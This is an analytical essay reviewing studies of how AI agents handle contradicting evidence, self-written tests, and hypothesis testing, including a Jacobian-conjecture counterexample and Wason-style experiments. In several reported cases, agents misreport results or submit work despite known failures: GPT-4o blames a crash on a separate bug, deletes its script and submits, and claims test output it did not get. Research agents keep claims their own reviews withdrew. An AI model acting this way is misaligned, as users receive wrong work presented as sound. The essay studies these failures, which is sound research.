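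The way the rate varies also makes the 68% a poor measure of stubbornness. The rate was highest, at 82%, in tasks that mainly require the agent to carry out a known procedure, and lowest, at 60%, in tasks that depend on testing hypotheses. This order is to be expected if much of the unused evidence consists of things like file listings. Claude Sonnet 4.5 performed best of the three models but left evidence unused in 81% of its runs, compared with 35% for GPT-OSS-120B. It also made more tool calls, so it had more opportunities to leave evidence unused.

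Human experts agreed with 95.7% of the labels they reviewed in a sample of 25 trajectories. This suggests that the arrows in the diagrams are mostly right, but the 68% and the 71% depend on missing arrows. The labelling model had instructions to leave out an arrow when in doubt, which would raise both figures. The paper's own example of a belief that never changed shows how this can happen. GPT-4o mistook a folder for a file, and its simulation failed. A later version of its script pointed to a file inside that folder, so the agent had in practice corrected the mistake. But it had not stated a new hypothesis, and the diagram contains no revision.

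A less prominent figure comes closer to measuring how often agents explain a result away. In 23% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's runs, 24% of GPT-4o's and 8% of GPT-OSS-120B's, evidence contradicted a hypothesis and the agent neither revised it nor proposed an alternative. These numbers need some caution too, because the paper reports results for individual models inconsistently. According to its table, Claude Sonnet 4.5 revised a hypothesis after contrary evidence in 41% of runs and GPT-4o in 21%, but the text gives 4% and 1%.

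### Excuses that do not fit the result

One of these unresolved contradictions is a clear case of explaining away. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to identify a molecule from its spectra, including a nuclear magnetic resonance spectrum. In this kind of spectrum, a signal's position depends on the surroundings of the hydrogen atoms that produce it, and its size depends on the number of those atoms.

The agent had proposed an isopropyl ester, whose isopropyl group contains two CH₃ units and therefore six equivalent hydrogen atoms. Its simulated spectrum had a signal for six hydrogens at position 1.46, but the measured spectrum had a signal for only three, at 1.43. The agent noted the difference and concluded that the compound was not the isopropyl ester. Two messages later it submitted the isopropyl ester as its final answer, reasoning that simulations are approximations and can contain errors.

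An error in the simulation could explain the gap between 1.46 and 1.43, but not the six hydrogens, which follow from the agent's own proposed formula and can be counted without a simulation. The final answer also cited a signal with four peaks at 5.05 as key evidence for the structure, although that signal contradicts it. By the standard rule, a hydrogen with n equivalent neighbours produces n + 1 peaks, so four peaks mean three neighbours. The corresponding hydrogen in an isopropyl group has six neighbours and should produce seven peaks.

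*MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a collection of situations that lead agents to act against the information they have, includes a similar case from programming. GPT-4o had to make a Python library warn its users when a calculation failed to converge. It edited the code and ran a script to see whether the warning appeared. The warning appeared, but GPT-4o's edit also caused the script to crash when the program tried to read position 9 in a row of 3 values. GPT-4o wrote that the crash was unrelated to its change and might be a separate bug, then deleted the script and submitted the patch.

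Old bugs do turn up during such work, so the agent's excuse could have been true. The agent could have easily tested it by restoring the original code and rerunning the same script. If the crash had gone away, the edit would have been the likely cause.

In another run, GPT-4o misreported its test output. It was repairing a function that returns probabilities, and after the edit some rows were still all zeros. The agent wrote that every sample now had non-zero probabilities, then removed its test script and submitted. Nothing in the record indicates that it noticed the zeros and chose to ignore them, so this looks more like a misreading than a rationalisation. The user gets a wrong answer either way, but a clearer test report might have prevented the misreading. It would probably not have helped the agent that blamed a separate bug, because that agent had read its error message correctly.

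To find out how often models make this kind of mistake, Zhang and colleagues cut off recorded runs right after the last script output and asked a range of models for the next step. A language model judged the replies. GPT-4o treated the bug as fixed, moved to finish or stopped doing anything useful in 31.1% of these situations, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 18.5%. Both models are now old. The situations were also harder than average, since they all came from runs in which GPT-4o had already submitted a patch despite visible failures.

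GPT-4o repeated its earlier mistake in 31.1% of these situations, which means it avoided the mistake in more than two-thirds of them. The researchers may have used a different version of the model for the original runs, so the comparison is not exact. Still, it suggests that whether a model dismisses a failure often varies between runs, even when the evidence is the same.

### Flaws that agents admit and leave in place

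Newer models can openly acknowledge problems in their work and still not fix them. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight agents on 100 research tasks based on published studies. The models included Claude Opus 4.8, Qwen3.7-Max and Gemini 3.5 Flash. In each run, the agent planned a study, searched the literature, ran experiments, wrote a report and reviewed its own work. In 660 of the 800 runs (82.5%), the agent identified a serious flaw and delivered the report without fixing it.

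This percentage is also a share of all runs, but here that means it may understate how often agents that found a serious flaw left one in place. That rate is 82.5% only if the agent found and repaired a serious flaw in every one of the other 140 runs, and it is higher if the agent found none in some of them.

One agent tested whether a simple model could forecast the energy demand of a building's heating and cooling system as well as a neural network. It reported that the simple model's error was 22.4% lower. But the neural network had barely learned anything. Its R² was 0.076, where 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means no better than always predicting the average. In its own review, the agent noted that values above 0.6 are typical, that the network was almost certainly broken and that the main finding was "therefore uninterpretable". It still left the 22.4% figure at the start of the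 abstract. Retraining the network would have addressed the problem, and so would comparing the results with a naive forecast that repeats the last value.

The agent accepted the objection in one part of the report and ignored it in another. It gave no reason why the flaw should not count, so it did not explain the flaw away. Qwen3.7-Max came closer to explaining a result away in a study of how batteries age. It had read the published study behind its task, which diagnosed ageing by fitting curves to voltage measurements. It considered working from data too, but it had no existing dataset, so it built a theoretical model instead. From this model, it expected a crossover between different forms of ageing as operating conditions changed. The results refuted this, because one form, the loss of usable lithium, dominated throughout. The agent then reinterpreted the results as transitions between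 two processes within that form.

Changing a claim after a refutation can be reasonable, since a failed hypothesis often suggests a better one. But the agent took the new claim from the same results that had refuted the old one, so those results cannot also test the new claim. The agent also did not return to the approach it had dismissed. In its final review, it questioned a secondary number but not whether the study had addressed the right problem.

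The 82.5% depends on the judgement of another AI agent, which read the reports, code, data and logs. On 50 runs that experts had also labelled, the experts had found 85.4% of the failures it reported, and it found 80.7% of the failures they had labelled. These are averages over 45 kinds of failure, and Fei and colleagues have less confidence in the labels for the group that includes unrepaired flaws, because they require more interpretation. The agents also had fixed limits on time and text, so some may have been unable to run another experiment. That could explain a missing experiment, but it doesn't explain why the abstract kept a claim that the review had withdrawn, since correcting it would have taken one sentence.

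Fei and colleagues point out that nothing in the set-up required the agent to change the report in response to the review. To the agent, the review is just more text to produce, so it can write a good one and complete the task as instructed without changing anything else.

### A true counterexample that five models rejected

In all of these cases, the agent held on to its own recent work. A model may also hold on to something it learned in training. A discovery in July 2026 about the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open since 1939, gave an unusual chance to look for this. The conjecture is about maps that use polynomials to send each point to another point. The Jacobian determinant measures how much such a map stretches volume near a given point. According to the conjecture, if this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another set of polynomials reverses the map, so two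 different points can never land in the same place.

Levent Alpöge, a researcher at Anthropic, published a counterexample that came from the model Claude Fable 5. It sends a point (x, y, z) to the point with these three coordinates:

F₁ = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

F₂ = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

F₃ = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

It takes only a few lines to show that two points share an image. At (0, 0, −1/4), every term with a factor of x or y outside the brackets vanishes, which leaves F₁ = z = −1/4 and F₂ = F₃ = 0. At (1, −3/2, 13/2), xy is −3/2, so 1 + xy = −1/2 and 4 + 3xy = −1/2. This gives

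F₁ = (−1/8)(13/2) + (9/4)(−1/2)(−1/2) = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4

F₂ = −3/2 + 3(1/4)(13/2) + 3(9/4)(−1/2) = −12/8 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0

F₃ = 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0

Both points therefore map to (−1/4, 0, 0). The remaining step, showing that the determinant is constant, takes much more work. When x = 0, most terms drop out and the determinant is −2 for any y and z. For other values of x, one has to combine nine derivatives of long polynomials and check that everything cancels except −2, and it is easy to make a mistake.

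Shortly after the discovery, 14 models from different developers received this map in a message from a user who thought they had found a counterexample. The message gave the determinant as −2 and listed three points with the same image. The models could not search the web and had learned in training that the conjecture was open. Seven of them confirmed the counterexample, among them GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Five rejected it, including GLM-5.2 and Nemotron 3 Ultra, and argued that the determinant was not constant. MiniMax M3 ran out of space before it reached an answer, and Claude Opus 4.8 asked for more information first.

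Some initial doubt was reasonable. Suppose one in a million such messages contains a real counterexample, and a model's check approves a false one 1% of the time. If the checks do not share a mistake, each approval multiplies the odds that the counterexample is real by about 100. After one approval, the odds are still 10,000 to 1 against it. After three they are even, and after four they are 100 to 1 in favour. With these illustrative numbers, a model should not accept the counterexample after a single calculation, but a few more should be enough. One user who showed the discovery to Claude Code reported that it verified the result in seven different ways.

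But the determinant is constant, so each of the five rejections must contain an algebra mistake. The model might have been sure the conjecture was still open, looked for a flaw, and accepted the first apparent one without checking it. It might also have made a mistake simply because the calculation is long. Either way, the answer would contain a wrong determinant followed by a confident rejection. The seven confirmations are no easier to interpret, since the model might have accepted the user's figure of −2 without working it out.

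As with the square root, asking repeatedly for the calculation alone would help separate the two explanations. If a model made clearly fewer mistakes in this determinant when the message left out the shared points and any mention of a counterexample, its prior knowledge probably caused the difference.

In the test's second version of the message, the user said that a cat had produced the formula by jumping on the keyboard. This time GLM-5.2 overcame its scepticism and calculated a determinant of −2 everywhere. It could evidently do the algebra, but a single pair of answers is not enough to tell whether the new story made the difference or the second attempt succeeded by chance.

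## Tests that contain the same mistake as the code

Suppose a user asks for a function that counts how many numbers in a list are at most n. For the list 3, 5, 7, 7, 9 and n = 7, the correct count is 4. A model that misreads "at most" as "less than" writes a function that returns 2. It then writes a test with the same list and works out the expected result from the same misreading. It gets 2 again, so the test passes.

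Unlike the agents in the last two sections, this agent never sees a contradicting result. It has no reason to edit the test, and its trajectory looks the same as that of an agent whose code is right. For this mistake the test is a self-confirming check, although it could still reveal a different bug, such as a loop that skips the last number. The finite element study labelled such checks non-independent and found them in 28.5% of its wrong submissions.

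The mistake can reach the test in two ways. The model may misread the task description both when it writes the code and when it writes the test. Or it may copy the test's expected result from the code, which is already in its prompt. Hiding the code from whoever writes the test prevents the copying but not the repeated misreading.

### How much a pass still proves

In the earlier Bayes example, a pass raised confidence from 0.8 to 0.92, because the test passed 90% of right programs and only 30% of wrong ones. That calculation assumes that a wrong program has no special tendency to meet a test with the same error. Suppose instead that half of the wrong programs meet a test that shares their mistake and therefore always passes, while the other half pass 30% of the time as before. A wrong program now passes with probability

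0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65

Out of 100 programs, the outcomes are these:

| | Test fails | Test passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code is right | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Code is wrong | 7 | 13 | 20 |
| Total | 15 | 85 | 100 |

Now 72 of the 85 programs that pass are right, so a pass justifies raising the agent's confidence only from 0.80 to about 0.85. Failures also become less informative. Of the 15 programs that fail, 8 are right (0.53, compared with 0.36 before), because many wrong programs now pass and mistaken tests cause a larger share of the remaining failures.

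Writing more tests doesn't help if they all come from the same reading of the task. With three tests whose errors are unrelated, about 58 right programs and 0.5 wrong ones would pass all three, so passing would support a confidence of 0.99 that a program is right. If half of the wrong programs share their mistake with every test, about 10 wrong programs also pass all three, and confidence stays at 0.85. A user can't tell from the number of passing tests whether the tests share the program's mistake.

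The one-half is invented, but something close to it is measurable. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, describes the problem with a formula from research on software reliability. Let b be the probability that the builder makes a certain kind of mistake on a given task, and t the probability that the tester misses it. Averaged over tasks, the chance that the mistake gets through is

mean of b × mean of t + covariance of b and t

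The covariance is positive when the tester tends to miss errors on the same tasks that the builder tends to get wrong. To measure the effect, Ghanem proposes dividing the tester's miss rate on the builder's own mistakes by its miss rate on mistakes from an unrelated source. A ratio of 1 means the two fail independently. In the example above, the ratio is 0.65/0.30, or about 2.2.

### Writing the test after the code

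The best evidence on copying comes from Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*. They collected faulty programs that models had written for three sets of Python problems, and kept the programs that failed no more than half of the reference tests, so that the faults were fairly subtle. Five models, including GPT-5-mini, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, then wrote tests. A fault counted as detected only if a test failed on the faulty program and passed on the correct one.

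In one experiment that imitated an ordinary coding session, five models each received a task, saw a faulty program presented as their own answer, and were then asked by the user to write tests. These tests detected about 14% of the faults. When the same models wrote tests in a fresh session from the task description alone, the tests detected 25%. All five models did better in the fresh session, by 7.9 to 17.7 percentage points.

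The loss was about the same, between 9.1 and 18.2 points, when the researchers put the faulty program in the prompt next to the description. So it may not matter much here whether the model seems to have written the code itself. Removing the description and leaving only the code lowered detection by just another 1.9 points on average, which suggests that the models were mostly working from the code.

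Konstantinou and colleagues had the models summarise the code first, reason step by step, or question and revise their first draft of the tests, but fault detection stayed 13 to 16 points below that of tests written from the description alone. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 7,789 tests with the question-and-revise method and 4,374 from the description alone, but the smaller set caught more faults.

These tests seem to have missed faults because their expected results were wrong. Tests written from the description detected more faults, even though they were often worse at finding inputs on which the faulty and correct programs behave differently. The other tests must quite often have used such an input but expected the wrong result, as in the "at most" example, where the list contains a 7 but the test expects 2. The researchers did not check the expected results directly, so this is an inference,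 but neither the number of tests nor the amount of code they ran explains the difference.

Seeing the code can help slightly if the code is right. In *Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), 11 older models wrote tests for similar problems. About 72% of their tests were right when the prompt contained only the description, compared with 73.9% when it also included a correct program and 47.1% when it included an incorrect one. Whether the code is right is still unknown when an agent writes its tests, so looking at the code first could raise the share of correct tests by a percentage point or two or lower it by about 25.

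However, Huang and colleagues also found that the gap between correct and incorrect code was 17.1 points when the code came from elsewhere, but only 8.5 when the model had written it. The gap differed greatly between models and even changed direction for some, so the average is weak evidence that models resist their own mistakes.

The same influence appears when a model only judges an expected result. Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis (2024), in *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?*, studied whether models describe what a program does or what its developers intended. They showed four models a Java method and a test, and asked whether the test's expected result was correct. DeepSeek V3 accepted correct results 55% of the time when the method was right, but only 39% when it contained a small fault the researchers had inserted. Accuracy also fell, by up to 15.4 points for GPT-4o-mini,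 when they replaced meaningful names in the test with names like "test0" and "var0". A name such as "shouldThrowForExistingPath" describes the intended behavior, so without it the model has less information to check the code against.

### When the mistake becomes part of the project

A test with the same mistake as the code can outlast the session that produced it. In *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026) put small faults into the code of 145 merged pull requests from the large Python projects SciPy, Qiskit and pandas. They kept only faults that the project's own tests missed but some test could detect. Claude Haiku 4.5 then wrote a test for each faulty version without seeing the correct one.

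Depending on the project, between 8.4% and 16.9% of the tests passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct code. Only 2.4% to 4.8% revealed the fault. In one SciPy example, the fault reversed a check so that an ordinary call raised an error, and the new test passed only if the call raised that error.

The method increases this imbalance. The model had up to six turns to revise each test until it passed on the faulty code, so a test could reveal the fault only if the model had failed to make it pass. Many test-writing tools work this way, but an agent that treats a failing test as a possible bug might do better. The model also worked from the old code, the new code and the differences between them, which give little information about the purpose of the change.

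Charoosaei and colleagues found that between 83% and 91% of the tests that enforced a fault still did so at the end of the project history they followed. When a developer corrects such a fault, the test fails, and the failure looks like a new bug. An agent that relies on the test could then put the old bug back.

The tests a model writes don't always match the code it is given, though. *Evaluating LLM-Based Test Generation Under Software Evolution* (2026) examines what happens when a program's behaviour changes. According to the summary by Charoosaei and colleagues, who cite more than 22,000 program variants, many of the tests still matched the original behaviour. Such a test would catch the change if it was a bug, but would raise a false alarm if it was deliberate.

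### Separate authors, same error

A model that writes tests without seeing the code can still get the expected results wrong. *Consistency Meets Verification* (Taherkhani, DaghighFarsoodeh and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "circularity of error" for cases where the code under test supplies its own expected results. But it also reports that when Gemma, a small Google model, wrote tests for one set of problems, only 35% to 51% of them were valid. Some of these errors will be random and tend to show up as failed tests, but misreadings that many writers share are harder to notice.

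In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) show how often separate attempts fail together. They repeated a well-known 1986 experiment in which 27 people independently wrote the same program and still made many of the same mistakes. In the new version, coding agents wrote the program, which decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The researchers varied the model, harness and programming language, and ran the 48 programs that passed a first screening on a million random inputs.

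Two or more of the programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. Using another language often made no difference. Among 146 pairs of programs in different languages, all with at least one failure, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs.

Most of the shared failures came from the step where the program decides whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but a smaller circle can sometimes contain them. For example, the circle through (−2, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 1) has a radius of 2.5, but a circle of radius 2 around (0, 0) also contains all three points. If the permitted radius is 2.2, the points fit, but a program with this mistake reports that they don't. A second agent that works out the expected result for a test could easily make the same mistake,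 even if it never sees the program.

Separate attempts still helped. When Ron and colleagues had three programs vote on each answer, average failures per million inputs fell from 387 to 131. The experiment covers only one specification, so the overlap may be quite different for other tasks.

### Training a model on its own answer key

Chauhan, Rajput and Kosaraju (2026), in *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?*, studied the "at most n" misreading under controlled conditions in self-play training. In this kind of training, a model writes practice tasks, some source supplies an answer key, and the model trains on its own solutions that match the key. If the key comes from running a program that the model also wrote, it has the same weakness as the expected result in a self-check, although developers often regard training as grounded when a program produces the key.

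The researchers first trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, on examples that treat "at most n" as "less than n", until it gave the wrong count in 92% of its answers to questions where the two readings differ. A version trained on fewer examples did so in 75%. They also planted a second error, which makes the model count from zero when it looks for "the k-th smallest" number. In the list 3, 5, 9, it would give 9 as the second smallest.

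In each round, the researchers asked the model for 3,000 tasks. A task on the planted errors had a one-sentence description, a program and an input. The model tried to solve each task eight times from the description and input alone. If between one and seven attempts matched the answer key, the task went into the training set with up to two of the matching solutions. In one version of the experiment, the answer key came from running the model's own program. In another, it came from a program that the original model, without the planted errors, had written for the same description. A control version left out tasks about the planted errors.

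These are the shares of correct answers to "at most" questions after three rounds:

| Run | Before training | Key from the model's own program | Key from the model without the error | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong planting, first run | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.58 | 0.02 |
| Strong planting, second run | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Weak planting, first run | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.23 | 0.04 |
| Weak planting, second run | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.29 | 0.04 |

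The result in the column for the model's own program was partly built into the experiment. The planting examples included programs with the wrong comparison, so the model wrote such programs too, and running them gave the wrong count. In the first round with strong planting, this happened on all 431 "at most" tasks that the researchers could check. Chauhan and colleagues describe this result as close to a check that the planting worked. Less predictably, training on these keys in the two weak runs raised the share of answers with the misreading from 75% to 83% and 88%, mainly because the model made fewer other mistakes and so applied the wrong reading more reliably.

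Running a program works as an answer key when the error concerns the programming language, but not when it concerns what a user means by a phrase such as "at most". Python rounds ties to the nearest even number, so 54.5 becomes 54, but the original model answered 55 or made the equivalent mistake in 61% of such cases. Training on keys from executed programs reduced this to 4% in both runs.

### Three gates, and a new mistake

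Even a correct key was not always enough. The study explains this with three conditions, or gates, that a task must meet before it can directly correct a false belief:

1. **The task touches the belief.** The false reading has to give a wrong answer. With the list 3, 5, 7, 7, 9 and a limit of 8, both readings give 4, so the task can't correct anything.
2. **The key differs from the belief.** With a limit of 7, the key has to be 4, not 2.
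3. **The solver sometimes reaches the key.** If all eight attempts give 2, none of them matches a key of 4, and the filter discards the task.

The model's own program fails the condition on the key. Tasks that drew the error about the k-th smallest number mostly failed the condition on the solver, because the model made that error in 99% to 100% of its answers. In one run with the better key, the key was right on 395 of the 428 tasks of this kind in the first round, but only one of them reached the training set. After six rounds, the model still made the error 96% of the time. In the same run, the number of "at most" tasks that reached the training set rose from 9 to 38 to 76 as correct answers became more common. After six rounds, 88% of the answers to these tasks were right.

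These counts help show where a correction is blocked, but they did not predict how fast the correction would happen. The run that started with only 9 usable "at most" tasks improved the most.

A self-check has similar requirements, although the study did not test this. The test needs an input for which the misreading gives a wrong result, and an expected result based on the correct reading. After the test fails, the model must be able to find the correct reading.

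The corrected models also made a new mistake. When the limit was not in the list, they often counted the next number above it. For 3, 5, 7, 7, 9 and a limit of 8, such a model would include the 9 and answer 5. The correct answer is 4, which even the old misreading gives. After three rounds, between 18% and 38% of answers to such questions were too high, compared with 1% to 7% before. Someone who tested the models only on lists containing the limit would have seen only improvement.

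The training tasks may explain this. Only 4 of 10,924 "at most" tasks had a list that did not contain the limit, so nearly every correction meant also counting the numbers equal to the limit. A rule that counts up to the next number in the list fits those tasks equally well. The researchers also found that 11% of the training solutions they could examine listed a number above the limit but still reached the right total. They did not establish which of these caused the new mistake.

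The researchers tried to supply the missing cases by asking the model for lists without the limit, but it wrote none in the 2,061 tasks they could check. Instead, it often changed the description, for example by adding that the limit does not count. That makes "less than" the correct reading, so a program written by the model without the planted error gives the same count as the misreading. Given the same request, the original model left out the limit in 27% of its tasks, but it often changed the description too.

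The study is also limited by its use of one small model and few runs, and the results varied a lot even between runs that started from the same planted model. The better key came from a model the researchers knew was free of the planted errors, so the improvement is an upper limit on what a second author can achieve. A developer who asks another model for the expected result doesn't usually know which mistakes the two models share. Even in this study, the original model sometimes made the k-th smallest error by itself, which gave a wrong key on 5% to 34% of those tasks.

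## Tests chosen so that the answer passes

An agent can write tests with correct expected results that still don't reveal an error in its code. Suppose it tests the leap-year function that checks only whether the year is divisible by four, using 2019, 2020, 2023 and 2024. It correctly expects only 2020 and 2024 to be leap years, and the function passes. A correct function would return the same four results, because the two versions differ only for century years such as 1900, which the agent didn't test.

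If the missing century rule is the only mistake the code could contain, right and wrong code are equally likely to pass these tests. Passing them is then no evidence that the code is right, however many ordinary years the agent tests.

Gaps like this are common. The finite element study found inadequate tests in nearly three-quarters of its wrong submissions. An agent may miss the decisive input because it doesn't know the century rule, or because it starts from its answer and picks cases that fit it. The second would be a form of confirmation bias, which means seeking or reading evidence in a way that favours what one already believes. Agents that explain away a bad result read evidence this way. The best-known method for testing whether they also seek it this way comes from an experiment on students.

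### Three numbers and a hidden rule

The psychologist Peter Wason (1960), in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a simple rule. To discover the rule, the students wrote down other sets of three numbers, with a reason for each, and learned each time whether the set fit. They were asked to announce a rule only when they felt highly confident. The rule was "three numbers in increasing order".

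One student tried 8, 10, 12, then 14, 16, 18, then 20, 22, 24, then 1, 3, 5. All four sets conformed, and she announced that each number is two more than the one before. Her tests could not have revealed the mistake, because every set that goes up by two also fits the actual rule, which was increasing order. A set like 2, 4, 7 would have exposed it. She found the right rule on her fifth announcement, after 17 minutes.

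Only six students were right the first time, although 21 were right eventually. Those six had tried eight sets on average before announcing an answer, while the 22 whose first announcement was wrong had tried fewer than four. Fifteen of the 22 had tried no set that conflicted with their own stated reasons.

Being told that a rule was wrong did not always help. One student announced that the middle number is the mean of the other two. Told that this was wrong, she tested three more sets and announced that the difference between the first two numbers, added to the second, gives the third. This is the same rule in other words. Wason suggests that such students thought they had changed the rule when they had changed only its description.

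### The ratio of incompatible to compatible tests

For each student, Wason divided the number of sets that were incompatible with the student's stated reasons by the number that were compatible. The ratio averaged 1.79 for the six students who were right immediately and 0.24 for the 22 who were not.

Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, adapted the experiment and the ratio to language models. In their version, a model states its current guess before every test. A test is compatible if its numbers fit that guess and incompatible if they don't, whatever the answer is. For example, in an invented game, the starting numbers are 5, 10, 15, and the hidden rule is that all three numbers are multiples of five.

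| Turn | Current guess | Test | Type of test | Fits the hidden rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Each number is five more than the last | 20, 25, 30 | Compatible | Yes |
| 2 | The same | 40, 45, 50 | Compatible | Yes |
| 3 | The same | 60, 65, 70 | Compatible | Yes |
| 4 | The same | 5, 10, 30 | Incompatible | Yes |
| 5 | Increasing multiples of five | 30, 10, 5 | Incompatible | Yes |
| 6 | Multiples of five in any order | | | |

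The sixth guess is right, so the count stops there:

I:C = incompatible tests / compatible tests = 2/3 ≈ 0.67

The first three tests did not refute the first guess. The fourth did, because its numbers fitted the hidden rule without going up by five. The fifth refuted the second guess in the same way.

Jhaveri and colleagues divide the total number of incompatible tests across a group of games by the total number of compatible ones. Wason averaged the students' individual ratios, and compared each reason with every later set as well as the one it was given for. The numbers for students and models are therefore not directly comparable.

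### What the models did

Each model played 80 games of 45 turns. The starting numbers in each game fitted at least four plausible rules. For −77, 75, −47, for example, the rule could be that all the numbers are odd, that the middle one is the largest, that the signs are mixed, or that at least one number is a multiple of three. The models received feedback on whether each test fitted the hidden rule, but not on their guesses. A game counted as a success if any guess was right, even if the model later abandoned it.

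The study covers eleven models, but three Qwen3 models appear twice, once with written reasoning before each answer and once without. The others include GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and all are now old. With the plain instructions, success ranged from 6% for the smallest Qwen3 model without reasoning to 73% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Every ratio was below 1, so every model mostly proposed numbers that fitted its own guess.

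The researchers found that runs with a higher ratio tended to have more successes, both among the models that reasoned and among those that did not. This does not establish that the choice of tests caused the successes, because failure can itself lower the ratio. A model that gets stuck on a wrong guess plays all 45 turns and can add dozens of compatible tests to the total, while a game solved early adds only a few tests.

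Reasoning also helped, without increasing the share of tests that went against the guess. When Qwen3-32B reasoned before answering, its success rate rose from 33% to 41%, while its ratio fell from 0.50 to 0.14. The two smaller Qwen3 models changed in the same directions.

### Two prompts borrowed from studies of people

Changing the instructions gives better evidence about cause. Jhaveri and colleagues tried two methods that psychologists had developed to help people with Wason's task.

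In the first, Dual-Goal, the model has to find and state two rules, one for numbers that fit the hidden rule, called DAX, and one for all other numbers, called MED. The answer to each test is "DAX" or "MED" instead of "yes" or "no".

With the second prompt, Think-in-Opposites, the model picks one feature of the example and builds a set with the opposite feature. If the example is in increasing order, the model might try a decreasing set. If that set also fits the rule, the order probably doesn't matter. The prompt also includes explicit advice to test sets that contradict the model's current idea of the rule.

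These are simple averages over the models in each group:

| | Plain instructions | Dual-Goal | Think-in-Opposites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success, six models with reasoning | 42% | 57% | 55% |
| Ratio, six models with reasoning | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.46 |
| Success, five models without reasoning | 19% | 13% | 25% |
| Ratio, five models without reasoning | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.50 |

The study's headline improvement, from 42% to 56%, is the average of the two prompts for the models with reasoning. Without reasoning, the models did worse with Dual-Goal and slightly better with Think-in-Opposites. Their ratio did not change significantly with Think-in-Opposites, so some of that prompt's benefit may not come from seeking contrary cases.

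A further experiment suggests that much of the difficulty is in thinking of the right rule. The researchers gave the three Qwen3 models a list of candidate rules, said all were equally likely, and allowed only five guesses and four tests. With plain instructions, the models succeeded in 69% to 79% of games, compared with 21% to 41% before. The list also made lucky guesses more likely. If it held the twelve rules used in these games, five different random guesses would include the right one 42% of the time. Think-in-Opposites roughly doubled the ratio for the two larger models, but their success rate rose by at most about two percentage points.

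An agent with a wrong program may be in a similar position. If it has never thought of the century rule, a general instruction to look for counterexamples gives it no particular reason to try 1900.

### Training the habit into a model

Jhaveri and colleagues also tried to make the improvement permanent. They recorded the tests and reasoning that models produced under Think-in-Opposites, then trained models to produce the same output under the plain instructions. On number rules that had not appeared in training, Qwen3-32B's success rate rose from 41% to 64%. Qwen3-8B's rose from 21% to 35%, an increase that narrowly missed statistical significance.

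The researchers then gave the trained models two different kinds of problem. In the Blicket test, which psychologists devised to study how children reason about causes, some objects switch on a machine and others don't. The model has to find out which objects matter and how they combine. The other test was hard competition mathematics, with up to five retries after the models were told an answer was wrong.

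| Problem | Qwen3-8B before | Qwen3-8B after | Qwen3-32B before | Qwen3-32B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blicket test | 32% | 34% | 57% | 77% |
| AIME 2025 mathematics | 33% | 60% | 73% | 80% |
| BeyondAIME mathematics | 30% | 40% | 52% | 54% |

The larger model improved significantly only on the Blicket test, and the smaller one only on mathematics. The researchers think the larger model had less room to improve in mathematics. That is plausible, but the smaller model had plenty of room to improve on the Blicket test and hardly did.

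The study also had no control model trained on its own tests under the plain instructions, so some of the gain may come from the extra training itself. When Qwen3-8B was trained on ordinary tests from a larger related model, with no mention of opposites, its success rate on the number rules still rose from 21% to 44%.

The mathematics results have limited bearing on self-checks. In those tests, the model was told that its answer was wrong, so the results measure how well it finds a different solution. An agent checking its own code first has to discover that there is a mistake.

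### When testing expected cases is the better strategy

A long-standing objection to calling all of this bias is that a test can fit a guess and still refute it, as Klayman and Ha (1987) point out in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*. In the invented game, the sequence 1, 6, 11 fits the first guess because each number is five more than the last. The answer to this compatible test would have been no, which would have refuted the guess on the first turn.

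They call a test of a case that should fit the guess a positive test, and a test of a case that should not fit a negative test. Which of the two can expose a mistake depends on how the guess and the true rule overlap:

| Relation | Example | Tests that can refute the guess |
|---|---|---|
| The guess is too narrow and lies inside the true rule | Guess: up by two. Rule: increasing | Only negative tests |
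| The guess is too broad and contains the true rule | Guess: divisible by four. Rule: leap year | Only positive tests |
| They overlap in part | Guess: up by five. Rule: all multiples of five | Both |

Wason chose his rule so that the obvious guesses would be too narrow. In the leap-year example, the faulty code's rule is too broad. In any 400 consecutive years, it classifies 100 as leap years, but only 97 are. All three errors are ordinary years classified as leap years, so testing a year that the code classifies as ordinary can never expose them.

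When guess and rule overlap in part, positive tests are often the better choice. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 cases fit the true rule, and that the guess also covers 100 cases, 80 of them correctly. The guess then wrongly includes 20 cases and wrongly leaves out 20. A random positive test refutes it with probability 20/100, or 20%, but a random negative test does so with probability 20/900, or about 2%. In general, if guess and rule cover the same share t of all cases, then

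P(positive test refutes) / P(negative test refutes) = (1 − t) / t

Positive tests are more likely than negative tests to find a mistake when the rule covers less than half of the cases and the guess covers about as many cases as the rule. Klayman and Ha argue that these conditions are common, for instance when doctors look for the causes of a rare disease. Even Wason's rule, "increasing order", meets the first condition, since it covers only about a sixth of all sets of three numbers. Positive tests didn't reveal his students' mistake because their guess, "up by two", covers far fewer sets than the rule does.

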